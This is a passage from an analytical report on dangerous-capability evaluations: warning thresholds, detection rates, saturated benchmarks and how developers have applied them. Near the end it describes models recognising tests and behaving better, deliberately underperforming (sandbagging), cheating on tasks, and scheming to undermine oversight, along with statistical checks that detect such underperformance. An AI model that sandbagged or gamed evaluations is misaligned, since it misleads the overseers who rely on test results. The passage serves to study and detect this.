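A developer can find gaps in a ladder with a Wright map, a chart that places models and questions on the same scale. The chart shows whether the questions cover the whole range of ability or cluster in one part of it (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026).

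METR (2024) proposed a ladder of this kind in an example protocol for testing whether models can do harm autonomously. It has seven levels, and the tasks at each level take people about four times as long as those at the level below. They range from tasks of 1 to 4 minutes to tasks of 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a vulnerability in a network and writing a worm that turns the network into a botnet. With the slope used above, neighbouring levels are about 1.2 logits apart, close enough for three or more to be in their useful range at once.

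METR's protocol adds up a model's average success rates at all seven levels and converts the total into a single time horizon. This can hide success on the tasks that matter most for an alert. In one of METR's invented examples, a model passes 70% of day-long tasks and nothing longer, and its time horizon is 8.2 hours. In another, a model passes 40% of day-long tasks, 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long tasks, but its time horizon is 2.8 hours because it does worse on short tasks. If the danger lies in month-long tasks, the second model is more dangerous. A developer should therefore also set alerts on success rates at the levels closest to the danger.

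Fitting one curve to all the tasks can also make a better model look worse. In a 2026 analysis, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. An alert based on that estimate could therefore come later for a better model.

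According to the same analysis, the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the recent pace, a factor of two is 3.6 months of progress. Under METR's protocol, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun the tests until the interval is clearly below it or treat the model as having crossed it.

Evaluators also need to add longer tasks before models reach the limit of the existing ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its standard tasks, and METR has measured time horizons of up to 27 hours with a newer set. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes halting development when the 50% time horizon passes two months. At one doubling every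 3.6 months, models would go from 27 hours to two months of full-time work, about 330 hours, in roughly 13 months. Evaluators would have to create and calibrate tasks of that length before then to be able to tell when models passed the threshold.

### The chance of missing a crossing

A well-placed alert is useless if the tests fail to detect that a model has reached it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem from four assumptions:

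- Evaluators can order tests by the severity of the danger they detect, on a single scale.
- Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, the rate at which the tests there detect a danger that is really present.
- Tests for dangers beyond a model's true level always come out negative, so there are no false alarms.
- The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it.

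Once a model has crossed a threshold, only the tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal the crossing. Divide that stretch into many small steps. The chance that the tests in one step detect nothing is 1 − sensitivity × the width of the step. Multiplying these chances together gives

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ sensitivity), with the integral running from the threshold to the model's true level

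If the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit and the model is 2 units past the threshold, the integral is 1 and the chance of a miss is exp(−1), or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an integral of 3, so either the tests must be three times as sensitive or the model must be 6 units past the threshold.

This is another reason to set the alert low. Suppose a unit of danger is one logit, the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, and the capability threshold is at 2.5, as in the worst case above. With the alert at 0, there is a 29% chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when models become dangerous. Lowering the alert to −2.5 reduces that chance to 8%.

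Bova and colleagues also ran simulations on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and the danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared highly sensitive tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. In some runs, sensitivity fell to only 0.1 for dangers above 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build tests for more severe dangers.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when detected |
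|---|---|---|
| High throughout | almost none | 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as high throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High, then 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as high, then 0.1 above level 6 | about 40% | 1.27 steps |

The lag in the last row is shorter than in the second row only because it excludes the crossings the tests missed. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold to a part of the scale with little testing, the chance of a miss rose above 80%.

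They also measured bias, the average amount by which the tests underestimate a model's danger. If sensitivity is constant, the bias settles at about 1 divided by the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, the estimate is 2 units too low, or a year of progress if models gain 2 logits a year. If sensitivity drops at higher levels of danger, the bias is small at first and then grows quickly, so a good record on mild dangers can give false confidence about severe ones.

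Because evaluators can't forecast the next level of danger exactly, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. With an exact forecast, all the effort would go at and just below that level. If evaluators test only near the frontier, the bias in their estimates grows over time, because each underestimate leads them to aim the next tests too low. If they test only around a distant threshold, they see no trend until models reach it, and may take the lack of a trend as a sign of safety. Delay makes both problems worse, since it leaves evaluators less time to build tests and fewer past results to guide them.

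The formula is less reliable than its precision suggests, because it treats the tests as independent chances of detection. If all the tests can fail for the same reason, adding more will not reduce that risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that testers use a model so badly that no test detects the danger, and a 5% chance of a miss otherwise. The total risk of a miss is then 24%. Bova and colleagues looked at published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, and concluded that they could not estimate the tests' sensitivities from the results. Their work is therefore better for comparing plans than for calculating the risk of a miss.

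### False alarms and misses

The assumption of no false alarms matters because the highest positive result sets the estimate. If a developer runs 100 independent tests for severe dangers, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 63%. Checking every positive result by hand reduces this risk.

An alert can also be correct but too early. In the worked example, if the central estimates are right, an alert at −2.5 comes 39 months before the capability threshold, and the safeguards would be finished at least two years before anyone needed them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents "tripwire" capabilities partly as a way to avoid difficult and costly measures for models that do not pose the risk. Setting the alert too low loses some of that benefit.

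The right balance depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that models will cross the capability threshold within 15 months. If the developer raises the alert and they don't, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent and they do, it pays the cost of a miss. Raising the alert has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In the example, suppose the difficulty of the dangerous task is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5, and growth is equally likely to be 2 or 4 logits a year.

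| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Raise the alert when p exceeds | Alert at ability | Score on the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 9 times as high | 10% | −2.3 | 9% |
| 99 times as high | 1% | −4.1 | 2% |

The alert at −2.5 is therefore right for a developer that considers a miss about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that fears a catastrophe would use a much higher ratio, and would need tests that work far below the easier test's useful range.

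Engineers already make such choices for failures that happen often. *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) describes a system that warns when a data centre is about to run short of capacity. It raises an alarm when the estimated chance of a shortage reaches 10%, which would be the right level if a miss did nine times as much harm as a false alarm. It catches 91.4% of the shortages, but nearly half of its alarms are false. That is acceptable because the response, such as pausing background jobs, does little harm.

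A warning system misses many more events when it must keep false alarms rare. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) set limits on the number of false alerts for each financial security per year. The system caught 11.5% of events with a target of half a false alert a year, 24.1% with a target of one, and 42.5% with a target of two. The typical warning time rose only from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days. These systems had many past events to learn from, but a developer has few or no past crossings of a dangerous threshold from which to estimate how many it would miss.

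A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. METR's 2024 protocol recommends very conservative thresholds for its first round of tests. When a model reaches one, the developer would usually pause and develop better tests instead of taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, similarly starts with cheap preliminary tests and has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones.

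In the worked example, an alert at −2.5 could trigger only monthly testing. With monthly tests, the developer could wait to start on the safeguards until the model's ability reached −0.8 and still finish in time in the worst case. If ability rises by 2 logits a year, this postpones the expensive safeguard work by ten months.

Staged responses also give a developer more chances to explain a warning away. METR notes that developers may be under intense pressure to design follow-up tests that produce the result they want, and calls for independent experts to examine those tests. Bova and colleagues describe how a developer facing a deadline might dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the tests, so that nobody debates them after seeing the results.

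### Whether the two tests share a scale

The lead-time formula assumes that the ability measured by the easier test also determines when models will pass the dangerous task. There is some evidence for a shared ability. Truong and colleagues found strong correlations between the abilities estimated from most of the benchmarks they used on models in training. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests this is because all language models learn mainly by predicting internet text. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should predict agents' results because they measure skills that tests of agents also require, such as planning and writing code.

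A correlation between two tests is not enough to establish a lead time, however. Any two skills that improve with model size and training will be correlated across a wide range of models. If abilities on two tests each have a standard deviation of 3 logits across models and their correlation is 0.9, predicting one from the other still leaves a typical error of 1.3 logits, or eight months of progress at 2 logits a year.

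Forecasts made in advance are a stricter check. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) first predicted a general rating of models, based on people's preferences between their answers, and then used that rating to predict agents' benchmark scores. It predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, and the best score was about 81%. The error is about half a logit, and the benchmark's faulty problems may explain part of it. This supports using a general measure, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were already well above the floor at the time of the forecast.

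*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether models' work on easy items predicts their ability on harder ones. It took items that the best earlier models had all passed and used a language model to compare how different models solved them. For models released between late 2025 and early 2026, its predictions of ability were typically off by about half a unit, compared with about 1.2 units when new models were assumed to be as able as the previous half-year's average. The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. Work in either of those fields also predicted ability in the other, but work in mathematics and science did not predict coding ability. An easier test for a cyberattack capability should therefore use cybersecurity or programming tasks, not general science questions.

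The same method failed when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, underestimating their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If those units are comparable to logits, an error that large would use up 12 to 18 months of the two-year central lead time. A developer would most need the warning when a new kind of model arrives, as happened here.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that warnings based on easier "precursor" capabilities can fail in two ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so that models cross it between two tests. More frequent testing and a lower alert threshold help with this problem. The two capabilities may also appear together because a third factor produces both, in which case no alert threshold helps.

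Better ways of using a model can also close the gap without new training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities, then 71% in a single attempt when given better tools and instructions. That gain of 3.8 logits is almost the entire gap of 4 in the worked example. A developer should therefore set alerts using the best methods available and leave a margin for better ones.

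A dangerous task may also need more than the skills the easier tests measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of whether models can copy themselves and keep running without human help. One found weak evidence that they can, and the other weak evidence that they can't. Neither showed a model doing this over a sustained period in realistic conditions, and the review concluded that a substantial gap remained between doing the component tasks and doing the whole task. Models could therefore cross a warning threshold based on component scores years before they can do the whole task.

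Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, offer a ladder that doesn't need a common scale. Each step is a skill necessary for the dangerous action. For scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, an early step is the ability to reason about the fact that others can affect it, and a later one is the ability to reason about undermining their oversight. If a skill really is necessary, a model without it can't take the dangerous action. But developers can't use the order of the steps to work out how many months remain after a model acquires a skill, and a model may find a route that its testers did not consider.

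Lewis argues that benchmark scores may give only an order, in which case dividing a gap in ability by a growth rate is meaningless. A developer can still get useful dates from an order of tests by recording how many months models took to get from 50% on each test in the ladder to 50% on the next. The developer then needs an assumption only for the last interval, from the hardest solved test to the dangerous task.

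### Evidence that would support a shared scale

The best support for that assumption would be successful predictions on tasks that models have since solved. A developer could take harmless tasks similar to the dangerous one, use the easier test to predict when models would pass each of them, and publish the predictions before the results came in. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends, for cyberattack capabilities, checking whether people can forecast how test results will carry over to new conditions and having outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

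Predictions of difficulty have to meet a high standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and requiring good predictions on similar tasks before making predictions about dissimilar, dangerous ones. Its example of good performance is an R² above 0.25 on new data. For predictions of difficulty, an R² of 0.25 would reduce the typical error by only 13%, from 1.5 logits to 1.3. Reducing it to 0.5 would take an R² of about 0.89.

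The distance between the tests should also stay the same across developers' models, and when testers give a model better tools. Better tools might raise ability by 3 logits on the dangerous kind of task and by only 1 on the easier test. If ability grows by 2 logits a year, that difference shortens the lead time by a year, and scores on the easier test would not show the loss.

METR has found that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends to those in software but at different levels. If the difference is stable, a developer can still use the software trend to estimate a lead time. For example, if time horizons in a dangerous field were always a tenth of those in software, and both grew tenfold a year, the field would trail software by one year. But even within a field, tasks that take people the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On software tasks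 that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. A developer that knows only how long a dangerous task takes people therefore can't tell how reliably a model would complete it.

Such a check can't include the dangerous task while every model fails it, so the developer has to estimate the uncertainty for that task from errors on similar tasks that models have since solved. If those errors were typically about 1.5 logits, the margin in the worked example would be reasonable. If some were as large as 3 logits, the amount by which the first reasoning models exceeded predictions, the alert would have to move down to −4, where models score 2% on the easier test and 50% on the lowest test in the ladder.

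## How dangerous-capability thresholds have held up in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first capability thresholds in 2023, and since 2025 developers have had to decide whether particular models have crossed them. Developers could seldom measure a dangerous capability directly, and most decisions instead depended on whether they could show that a model lacked it.

### How three developers define their thresholds

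Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
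- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

None of these is a test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific details of how it will test whether a model has crossed them. The fourth comes closest to a measurement. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the pace expected without AI's help and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the growth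 rate doubles, as it does in the worst case of the lead-time example, where growth rises from 2 to 4 logits a year.

Version 3.4 sets no alert threshold below the fourth capability threshold, though Anthropic writes that adding earlier or easier-to-measure ones "may be sensible". Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also does a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

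An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, let the company keep its lighter safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, though it didn't quantify that margin. Under the current version, the threshold for automated research counts as met once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so Anthropic no longer has to show that a model is well below it.

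OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability. For a Critical capability, it must also have them during development. Reaching High can therefore give early warning of Critical, but only if the developer uses the time between them to prepare. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds and gave no details of its capability tests.

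Google DeepMind has come closest to using the kind of alert threshold that the lead-time formula describes. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework paired each critical capability level with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds were meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress.

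### Ruling a capability out

A developer can rule out a capability if a model does badly on tasks that any model with the capability would do well on. Suppose models become dangerous at an ability of 4 logits, and the developer has a test of 50 written-answer items, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model at the threshold would pass about 49 of them, or 98%. The table shows the highest ability still plausible, at 95% confidence, for each possible score.

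| Items passed out of 50 | Highest plausible ability | Is a threshold at 4 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 40 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 45 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 47 | 4.1 | No |
| 49 | 6.9 | No |
| 50 | No limit | No |

A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's ability, and a score of zero doesn't show how far the model still has to go. The argument also fails before the test is completely saturated, somewhere between 40 and 45 passes if the danger could begin at 2.5 logits instead of 4.

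Faulty marking can make a model that has saturated a test appear to be below a dangerous-capability threshold when it isn't. If the marking rejects 8% of correct answers, even a model of unlimited ability will pass only about 46 items. A developer who assumes a ceiling of 100% will put that model's highest plausible ability at 3.6 and conclude that it is below the threshold.

Harder items delay the point at which a test can no longer rule out the threshold. If the items have a difficulty of 3, the developer can rule out a threshold at 4 for any score up to 30 out of 50, which corresponds to an ability of 3.4. The easier test reaches its limit at 46 passes, or an ability of 2.4. The harder test therefore remains useful for one more logit of ability, which takes six months to gain if ability rises by 2 logits a year.

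Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its published account of the model's test results, describes a test that could no longer rule out harmful manipulation capabilities. A version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals tried to run simulated influence campaigns, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

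Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this conclusion depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for that threshold more recent than one from May 2026. Tests that need expert labour are harder to repeat, which matters because a developer that tests more often can set its alert threshold higher.

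### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while its May 2025 policy was still in force. One threshold under that policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out this ability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated those tests. According to the model's system card, Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model did not meet the threshold.

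People who work with a model may notice weaknesses that a test misses, so the survey was some evidence. But it didn't place the model on the ability scale, so it couldn't be used to estimate how far below the threshold the model was or how long it would stay there. The 16 respondents also worked for the company that made the model, and colleagues can overlook the same things.

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR had access to unpublished material, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

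METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound of more than 60. This bound was so high because the model passed over 80% of the tasks, leaving few failures to show where its ability ended. The upper bound is almost two and a half doublings above the central estimate, or nearly nine months of progress at METR's recent pace. A developer whose threshold was a time horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, could not have used this measurement to rule out that the model had reached it.

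METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. METR then had difficulty measuring Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Even if a model failed all five, its true pass rate on tasks of that length could be as high as 45%, assuming that the five are a random sample and the model tries each once.

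### Whether new benchmarks can keep up

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that fixed benchmarks were becoming less useful for establishing upper bounds on what models can do. The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models by mid-2027.

Cost is a large part of the argument. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA cost about $100,000. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Models also improve while a benchmark is being built, so it may be saturated before it is finished.

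METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long such a set would last. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would pass half the 32-hour tasks after about five months. With a discrimination of 0.85 per doubling, they would pass 90% after about 14 months, in spring 2027. This matches the researcher's date, but it assumes that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way.

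Harder tasks have extended the range of the tests so far, including the new set on which METR measured a 27-hour time horizon. The prediction for mid-2027 therefore remains untested, but this has already required new tasks and more expert time.

The researcher considered three alternatives to benchmarks. The first was uplift studies, which compare how well people do a job with and without AI. They measure a model's effect on real work, but they are hard to organise and can take months, by which time newer models may have appeared.

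METR found another problem in its own uplift trial with software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it without AI. This removed cases with large gains, so METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Many developers also had AI agents work on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure of the speed-up. METR concluded that the method had become unreliable.

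The second alternative was expert judgement, gathered through forecasting studies or larger and more rigorous versions of the Opus 4.6 survey. Outside forecasters may lack information that only the developer has, and outsiders may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

The third was assessment by outsiders with access to a company's internal information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company redacted information that was important to METR's conclusions.

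METR's later assessment at Anthropic was less open because the company redacted some of the evidence. METR had access to the redacted evidence, but writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Outside assessment can reduce the conflict of interest in a company's own survey, but it cannot make up for missing measurements.

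### Safeguards for capabilities that nobody could rule out

A developer can apply safeguards before it has confirmed that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out, and under its policy at the time that was enough to apply the safeguards.

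It is still unclear whether this precaution came before the capability. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people obtain or use such weapons. This describes a policy, so it does not show when the capability appeared.

The safeguards also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Deciding early to apply safeguards gives no lead time for uses of the model that they don't cover.

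Two cases from 2025 came closer to the intended order. In June, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack capabilities but not the critical level. It thought a later version might reach that level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

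On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

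OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

The precaution came 25 days before the confirmation and before any public release, but after the model already had the capability. It was therefore early for users, but it gave no lead time inside OpenAI, where a Critical capability calls for safeguards during development.

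OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These decisions were partly a response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, not only to the threshold.

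The new monitoring will continue to use computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models used. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so it knew that Critical was the next level. If it had built the isolated systems when the first model reached High, it would have interrupted less work in August. OpenAI has since promised to revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

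### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has left an unusually detailed record. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows it through the company's risk reports and its filings for a stock-market listing:

- **14 August:** Anthropic's risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.
- **26 October:** Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
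- **2 November:** It added that it had failed to identify one in time before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** It announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

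The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The disagreement is about when the threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

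On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expectations, so the announcement does not settle whether Cotra was right about the acceleration already observed.

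METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether a factor of 1.97 is really below the threshold of 2. Under METR's 2024 protocol, such a threshold would count as crossed unless further tests settled the matter. If it was crossed by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it. At double the normal pace, that is equivalent to nearly eight months of normal progress.

Because expectations count, a developer can declare the threshold met before the benchmark results arrive, so the threshold works partly as an alert. This also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models.

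Crossing this threshold has limited consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model crossing this threshold, but a doubled pace is not a property of any single model.

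In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. This concern has some support, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Revising a threshold may improve a vague definition, but it also makes the record harder to interpret, because old and new assessments may refer to different capabilities. However, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met in November, when it could have waited for more data.

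### Why a measured score is a lower bound

Even an unsaturated test measures only what a model did under particular conditions. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, unless the result came from luck, cheating or leaked answers, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts.

In the example of a 50-item test, a model that passes 45 items has a highest plausible ability of 3.2 logits. The developer can conclude that it is below a threshold of 4 logits only if better methods would add less than 0.8. A model that passes only 25 items has a margin of 3.5 logits, which is still smaller than the 3.8-logit gain in Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo. With a gain that large, the developer could not conclude that either model is below the threshold.

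Developers can narrow this gap by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, as Anthropic did for manipulation. They should use past improvements on similar tasks to set the margin they leave for better methods, because a standard error calculated from passes and fails does not account for such improvements.

Models that recognise a test can also distort the result. METR reports that AI systems usually know when they are being tested and choose to behave better. Most of that evidence concerns behaviour such as following rules, but METR warns that capable models may also deliberately underperform on other tests, which is known as sandbagging. In April 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the areas for which it was still developing tests.

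METR checked for sandbagging (strategic underperformance) when it evaluated GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. METR also found many cases of cheating, which raises scores. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is visible and reflects what the model is doing.

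Anthropic's August risk report lists limits on its assessment of misalignment. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Each of these would make a test result look more reassuring than it should.

### What item response checks can detect

Evaluators can use item response models to check a model's test results for unusual patterns without reading its reasoning. Statisticians call this kind of check person-fit. Suppose a test has five easy items with a difficulty of −2 and five hard ones with a difficulty of 2, and a model passes five. The simplest formula gives it an ability of 0 whichever five it passes. At that ability, the chance of passing exactly the five easy items is 28%, while the chance of passing exactly the five hard ones is less than one in a billion.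 A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones therefore stands out, even if its total score looks ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tried the method in their August 2026 study of safety benchmarks. They told models they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they were. The instruction applied to every item in some runs and to only some items in others.

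Person-fit analysis flagged at least 80% of the runs in which models changed their behaviour selectively, but only 35% of those in which they changed it uniformly, because a uniform change looks like ordinary behaviour at a different ability. The median change in the uniform runs was 1.7 logits. If a model could hide that much ability on a test of dangerous capabilities, it would conceal about ten months of progress, assuming a rate of 2 logits a year.

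Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of all the altered runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had set the person-fit check to also flag 10% of unaltered models. If one model in a hundred were underperforming selectively and the check caught 90% of such models, only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sandbagging.

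The researchers could also estimate scores on several benchmarks from about ten items, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost, by choosing each item according to the model's previous answers. Shorter tests could let developers check models throughout training instead of only before release. But shortening a saturated test does not fix the saturation, and items chosen for today's models may not be informative for more able ones.

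These checks are less suited to the first assessment of a new model. A model that underperforms evenly from the start looks like a weaker model, because there is no earlier result at its full ability to compare against. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and did not test models trained to evade the checks, which may be harder to catch.
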